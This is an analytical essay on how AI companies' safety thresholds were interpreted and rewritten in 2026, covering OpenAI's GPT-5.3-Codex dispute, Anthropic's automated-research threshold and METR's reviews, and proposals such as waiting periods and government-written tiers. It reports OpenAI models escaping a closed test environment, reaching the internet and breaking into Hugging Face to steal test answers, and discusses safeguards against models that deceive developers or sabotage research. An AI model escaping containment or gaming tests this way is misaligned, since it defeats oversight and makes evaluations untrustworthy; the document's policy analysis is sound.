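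Timing also limited the trial's value. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic was assessing Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the results ambiguous partly because stronger models become available before such a long study ends. If a threshold depends on studies like this, the evidence will usually be about a model that the company has already replaced.

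The study still helped narrow disagreement among forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions. They also said they would associate a fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the study with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A regulator could do more with an agreed relationship like this than with another test that every new model passes.

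### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's cybersecurity classification led to a dispute over what High required. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Since January, that law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment among those due before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied them.

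OpenAI replied that the duty had never arisen. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that the wording could suggest a duty for every High model used internally, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI said it meant that the safeguards are needed "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

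On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had a serious problem, because it came close to admitting in the same document that its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the event, and wrote that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on the risks of internal use. Its published defence relied on the model's lack of autonomy, and did not argue that the safeguards were in place or that internal use was small.

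The text favours this reading. The framework sets out a tier and a list of safeguards that go with it, and OpenAI promised to make the autonomy condition "more explicit in future versions", which suggests that it was not explicit in this one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI could have narrowed the duty openly by publishing a change to its framework, as SB 53 allows, but it presented the narrower duty as what it had meant all along.

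OpenAI's interpretation makes more sense as safety policy than as a reading of the words. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after an hour could probably not sabotage a research programme or escape and keep running, so it's reasonable to reserve expensive internal controls for models that are good at hacking and can also follow a plan for longer.

But on that reading somebody has to establish whether the model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's evidence on this was weak. OpenAI said it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and relied on substitutes, backed by the judgement of its own experts. Elsewhere in the system card, it described the model's results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, saw it still making progress on difficult problems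 after tens of hours. The Midas Project said that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex could have carried out a long plan of its own, but that possibility would be hard to rule out.

OpenAI therefore used two standards of proof for one model. It applied the safeguards for hacking ability because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, but withheld them for autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model was above one. Had it treated autonomy as it treated hacking, the lack of a good test would have triggered the duty even on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed clause. This seems to me the weakest part of its defence.

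California's Attorney General could have tested the argument by suing. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which only has to pick its own plan, describe it honestly, and either follow it or change it.

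### The same clause in July 2026

Autonomy became an issue again five months later, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently acted on their own for days. She still listed protection against misalignment among the things a High rating is supposed to trigger, without mentioning the autonomy condition that OpenAI had promised to spell out.

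Johnston argued that OpenAI's earlier defence could not apply to these models because they were High in cybersecurity and had now shown long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were required on either reading. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

Several experts argued that the models had even reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development, but the wording was again ambiguous. One route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston himself acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The other requires a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The break-in looks closer to this, but whether it qualifies depends on what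 counts as new and how well defended Hugging Face was.

The restrictions that OpenAI imposed in August, which Fortune (2026) also reported, concerned a different model, Astra.

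## March 2025 to December 2026: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

AI models that speed up AI research could leave less time to prepare for the models that follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore each set thresholds for this ability. Anthropic rewrote its threshold three times in 2026, and in November it announced that it had met the newest version. By then it had dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready.

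### Four wordings in 16 months

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and the higher, AI R&D-5, was the ability to make about two years of progress in one year.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. But it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In biology, a similar "zone of ambiguity" had led the company to apply stricter safeguards as a precaution. This time it treated the threshold as not crossed but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing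 AI R&D-4 would have required a written case about much the same danger, so Anthropic did something close to what the threshold required without accepting that the requirement had taken effect.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. Its single threshold for automated research is met if a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Anthropic therefore never had to settle whether a later model had crossed AI R&D-4. A separate threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets.

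Readers pointed out that the new wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning. It also made AI's ability to replace the company's research staff a second way to meet the threshold. It replaced the historical baseline of 2018–2024 with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", and it shifted the test from what one model could do to the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Anthropic said on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the substance. The policy's changelog more accurately refers to "some substantive changes".

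The edits of 8 July made the threshold harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without it, measured over at least three generations of models. In April it was enough that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this must seem "likely".

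| Version | What meets the threshold | Baseline for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. AI R&D-5: a model that could cause dramatic acceleration | For AI R&D-5, average progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or doubled progress that could accelerate further | The rate expected without significant AI help |
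| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all research staff, or doubled progress that seems likely to accelerate further | The rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate seen without it |

Suppose a company's best sustained pace before AI helped much was 10 points a year on some index of capability. The easy ideas have since run out, so it would now manage only 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it manages 12. Under the April wording, progress has doubled, from 6 to 12. The July wording adds a second baseline, the earlier pace of 10, and 12 is only a fifth higher than that, well short of double.

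Anthropic had this kind of case in mind. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the work of making better AI. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may well stay steady. That is a sensible reason for the edit, but it means AI could be responsible for half of a company's progress without meeting this part of the test. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

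### What it takes to double progress

Under the staff-replacement condition, models must be able to fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the models could cost up to $5 billion a year. The condition is demanding because it covers the entire research staff. A system that could replace 95% of them would not meet it, even though it might already have transformed the company.

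The other condition, a doubling of progress, could therefore apply much earlier. For the doubling to count, it only has to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.

Anthropic's policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If training compute triples every year, and better algorithms triple what the company gets from each unit of compute, the combined gain is ninefold a year (3 × 3). To double that rate, the company must make two ordinary years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

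Researchers who work twice as fast would fall far short of an 81-fold gain in a year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a post on her own blog, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that researchers mainly improve the algorithms, while compute keeps growing at its own rate. In the policy's example, compute still contributes a factor of 3, so an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold in one year, which would ordinarily take three.

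Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so tripling their speed does not triple the rate at which they find improvements. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labour and experimental compute matter equally. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of researchers' speed, and tripling it takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Applied to the policy's example, her assumption gives a short formula. If L is the number of times faster that researchers work, and the ordinary pace is 1:

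overall pace = (1 + √L) ÷ 2

The 1 stands for compute, which grows as before, and √L stands for algorithms. The formula averages them because each accounts for half of ordinary progress in the example.

| Researchers' speed | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain including compute | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
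| 9 | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

Doubling every researcher's speed would thus raise the overall pace by only about a fifth. Cotra herself estimates that about a tenfold speedup is needed today, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report.

Such reports deserve some caution. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI was as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour of work, including time in meetings. The author thought this very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that an eightfold rise in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even a real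 fourfold gain would leave the pace at 1.5 in the table.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

As outside reviewer of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the new policy, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation.

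Anthropic covered the revised threshold in its next Risk Report, published in August. The report described the company's position as of 15 July, a week after the stricter wording took effect. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private report, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

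Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate's error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration), there would be a 46 per cent chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would lower that chance, though probably not to a negligible level. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

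METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The cause of the 2025 speedup was also in doubt, because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced it, even if its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it.

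The burden of proof decided the outcome in this case. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would have been weak evidence of that. Since February 2026, the research threshold has counted as met only once Anthropic *determines* that it is. A plausible crossing that most of the experts doubted therefore triggered nothing in August, although it would probably have triggered precautions a year earlier.

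### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a broader study on 5 November, the same day as its review. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

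The main measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

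AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerned well-specified tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far that finding extends to messier work.

The estimate also depends a good deal on method. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Since 1.1 would mean almost no change and 2.9 would be far over the threshold, the benchmark evidence alone could hardly settle whether Anthropic had crossed it.

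METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. On a simple reading, 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That would still satisfy Anthropic's condition on causes, which requires AI to be responsible for a substantial part of a doubling, not all of it.

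Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some merit, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is about. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might have made the disagreement public without ending it.

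Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The published estimate narrowly supports her on the pace of progress, but she had to rely on conclusions about the role of AI whose reasons Anthropic had redacted. The policy's last condition, that further acceleration seems likely, also needs separate support. METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, a point Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But seeing no obstacle is weaker evidence than a forecast that has already come true.

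### The finding in the share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and reported its conclusion in the paperwork. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. The amended prospectus also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

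In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The amendment also removed the statement that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the statements in the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the pace of research across models, including some that Anthropic has yet to build.

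A good argument for acting on expectations is that benchmarks show faster research only after a delay. Suppose, hypothetically, that research doubles in speed in January. The first model to benefit is ready for testing in July, and the two more needed to tell a trend from a lucky result take until the following January. A company that waited for the benchmarks would react a year late. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in the prospectus, writing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

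But the policy sets no time limit on the word "expect". Read literally, it would mean that a company confident in 2023 that AI would double the pace of research by 2028 had met the threshold five years early. Anthropic presumably means something nearer, but nobody outside the company can say how near. The filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or a date. Forecasts for future models were also among the material that METR could not publish. Outsiders can't dispute this finding as they could a benchmark result, because they would need to see the forecast.

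A prospectus was also an odd place to publish this, because the people most concerned with AI safety would have looked elsewhere. But investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to mention the threshold there. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic updated the policy page on 2 December, and the newest policy listed there was still Version 3.4.

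### What Anthropic must now do

The finding of November 2026 did not require a pause. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, which the company had not fully defined. Anthropic was also still committed then not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so the finding might have stopped training if it had come in November 2025.

Version 3.0 had replaced that commitment with a list of company plans and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to fund "moonshot" projects in computer security and to test systematically whether its models pursue the wrong goals. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established programmes that pay outsiders for finding them. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would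 record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic announced in April, long before the finding, that it had launched the moonshot projects.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue that even attackers backed by leading states, or its own chief executive, could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should also have strong evidence that nobody has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic wants that evidence to meet a very high standard for models this capable, because the AI systems being assessed may have done much of the research behind it. But the company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

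Anthropic's firmer duties concern disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next report after August's is due by February 2027. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. The determination of 10 November does not necessarily start that 30-day period, because it was about models that Anthropic was expecting.

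The same distinction affects external review. Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the company meets the threshold but that its newest model does not. Under a literal reading of the policy, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and its next Risk Report might not need any external review. Anthropic probably did not intend this. The definition fits Version 3.0, in which a particular model had to cross the threshold, but since April a company can also meet it through the pace of its research.

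The other half of the rule also leaves room for judgement. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. The trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review on its own initiative since April. Given how much METR had to leave out, it would be hard to argue that a public report on this subject gave readers enough information to judge the conclusions.

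A compulsory review would subject Anthropic to some real scrutiny. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see every section of the report with only legally necessary redactions, receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep trade secrets confidential but may otherwise criticise the company freely. METR's review of the August report appeared in November, which is too slow if the pace of research is doubling.

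### The argument over the pause promise

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI call the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy required safeguards that would keep Anthropic's own risks at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that this was the wrong aim, because the danger to the world depends on all developers. If one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

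Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That metaphor weakens the board member's argument, because Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to temptation, and a promise to pause is useful for the same reason. By its own account, Anthropic dropped its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and the old policy already allowed some exceptions for reckless competitors.

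Critics also felt the company had broken a promise. One recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Other AI companies had imitated the original policy, so the retreat could make them less willing to keep their own promises.

The defence is stronger on honesty. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause alone, keeping the promise in print would have misled people who relied on it. The new policy also requires more disclosure in some ways, since Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that his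 initial scepticism about the reports had been wrong, because the August edition revealed many things, some alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. METR was able to compare the public and private estimates of acceleration because they existed.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers the more likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell. The policy then leaves the decision to Anthropic, which says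 it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The rewrite replaced a promise about conduct with a promise about information. That seems a poor exchange to anyone who believed Anthropic would have paused, and a fair one to anyone who didn't. Either way, the information has to reach people who can act on it, and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence on the research threshold.

### The same ability at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

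Google DeepMind has not reported a comparable crossing. FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's research thresholds, for acceleration and for automation, as "not reached". The company has since released newer models. Its acceleration threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a figure, so it is unclear whether an increase of 1.9 times would cross it.

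OpenAI has one threshold below Anthropic's and one above it. A model reaches the lower one, High in self-improvement, when its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good engineering assistant. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work about ten times as fast, a model could reach High long before it met Anthropic's threshold. Critical is the higher one, because one way to reach it amounts to a fivefold acceleration for several months, while Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration. Under these definitions, a company in Anthropic's position in November 2026 would probably have been at High and well short of Critical.

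The research intern that OpenAI announced in September has its own definition, but that milestone could easily overlap with the High threshold, because even an intern that often needs human help might save a researcher as much time as a good assistant would.

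## August to December 2026: proposals to replace self-assigned tiers

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president, said the company's new requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", and OpenAI would still be judging that level itself.

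Over the next four months, AI companies, a committee of British MPs and Californian officials proposed alternatives to self-assigned tiers. Some would start a duty at a fixed event, so that nobody has to measure capability first. Others would have a government write the tiers or test the models. None had become law by early December, although OpenAI and Anthropic had each begun to apply some similar rules to themselves.

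### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, it runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended before staff use it, and adds protection against misuse by the public before release.

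The move itself triggers the review, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model's autonomy. This trigger would have avoided much of that argument, because nobody disputed that OpenAI's staff were using the model.

A review still needs a standard for passing, and that standard will probably depend on what the model can do. The stages also need boundaries. If a researcher lets an unreleased model fix bugs in the code that trains it, and twenty colleagues start doing the same, this could count as research on the model or as staff use of it, and OpenAI decides which.

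In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed an obligation that would begin during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes a safety case harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power. For now, the evidence would fall short of what those industries expect.

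OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. All of this is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it. But if the company wrote the stage reviews into the framework that California requires it to publish, the state could fine it for skipping one.

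### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei opposes a general pause.

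The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company with a model that had "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, even if nobody had found the model dangerous. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw the line for restricted uses somewhere between writing code to filter data, which AI models have done for years, and building a successor with no human involvement.

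Somebody would have to decide whether a new model was significantly better, and which earlier model to compare it with. Suppose the law defined "significantly" as 10 points on a capability index. A company whose research model scores 100 then builds models that score 106, 112 and 118, a month apart. If officials compare each model with the one before, no waiting period begins. If they compare it with the last model cleared for research, the model that scores 112 triggers a waiting period. Requiring a wait for every new model would avoid the problem, but it would also delay trivial updates.

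The index is harder to choose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

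A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so it could be used for a waiting period as well as for the limits Pachocki had in mind.

But a regulator would have to specify the perplexity measure carefully. Two models could predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of e^−200, but have different perplexities because they split it into different numbers of tokens. A model that split it into 100 tokens would have a perplexity of e^2, or 7.4, while one that split it into 80 would have a perplexity of e^2.5, or 12.2. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this. A harder problem to fix is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting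 ordinary text. A company that wanted to avoid a wait would also have a reason to produce a poor score.

A week after Stanciuc's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. Companies would thus share one set of capability tiers instead of each writing its own. Measuring capability "relative to people" would require the same choices of tasks and comparison groups that made Google DeepMind's percentiles hard to apply, and percentiles could not measure capability beyond that of the best human.

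### How much delay a wait would cause

A wait of 75 days would delay progress by much less than 75 days, because researchers can keep using the older model. Suppose the old model lets them work at twice the ordinary pace and the new one at three times. In 75 days with the old model they do 150 days of ordinary work, when the new one would have let them do 225. At the new pace they make up the missing 75 days of work in 25 days, so the delay is 25 days. In general:

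delay = length of wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

This ignores limits on computing power, but it shows why the wait matters most when a new model is a big improvement. If the new model raised the pace only from 2 to 2.2, the same wait would set progress back by about a week.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported the group's median estimates, which have wide uncertainty. The calculation for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

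| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Lifland estimates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the estimate slightly understates the effect.

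Lifland likes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than block models that cross a capability threshold without better safeguards. A limit on compute avoids the dispute over "significantly greater", but compute is a proxy for capability. His more basic disagreement with Amodei is about how long a slowdown must last. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

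### Hazard levels written by government

A waiting period leaves the companies' own tiers in place. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document that names no author or issuing body, proposes that the US government write the tiers instead. It models this on how the Department of Energy categorises nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels.

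Under the proposal, the national standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan to implement them. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then have full access to models and facilities to test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. The proposal does not include a way to appeal.

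Under a common scale, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer measure help with biological weapons against different baselines, and neither could rewrite a threshold that its next model was about to cross. Testing the levels against real incidents is also a good idea, because a scale would need more work if it put the models that attacked Hugging Face in a low tier.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because officials can categorise a nuclear facility largely by the type and weight of the radioactive material it holds. The only similar measure for AI is training compute, which is becoming a worse guide to capability. The agencies would therefore face the problem that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been working on since 2023, with six months to solve it, and they might well end up writing "significantly" too. That would still be an improvement in one way, because examiners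 would apply the same word to every company and could build up a record of decisions.

China already has official guidance on the principles for grading AI safety risks, in an appendix to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). National Technical Committee 260, one of the country's standards bodies, prepared the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework warns in its foreword that AI is beginning to show signs of recursive self-improvement.

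California may take a more modest step. The state recommendations of 18 November call for California to set baseline standards, whereas SB 53 now leaves each large developer to write its own thresholds. A baseline could be just a minimum level of detail, or it could be a minimum set of safeguards at a given capability, which would be close to an official tier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, argued that California also needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

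### Tests by somebody other than the developer

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' internal evaluations, independent assessments and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Government testing would be mandatory before the release of "frontier-defining models".

How many models this would cover depends on what "frontier-defining" means. If it means the most capable model so far, a rival that matches it four months later might escape the test, although it could do just as much harm. If it means any model above a fixed capability level, the number will grow every year. Microsoft supports direct government testing on the grounds that such models have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, which fits the first reading better. A careful law would probably need both definitions, with a full test for the most capable model and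 a shorter one for models that catch up.

Testing before release would also miss months of internal use. Microsoft addresses this separately, with "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research. People could keep using AI as an assistant, but safeguards and limits would become stricter as the systems became more autonomous and capable.

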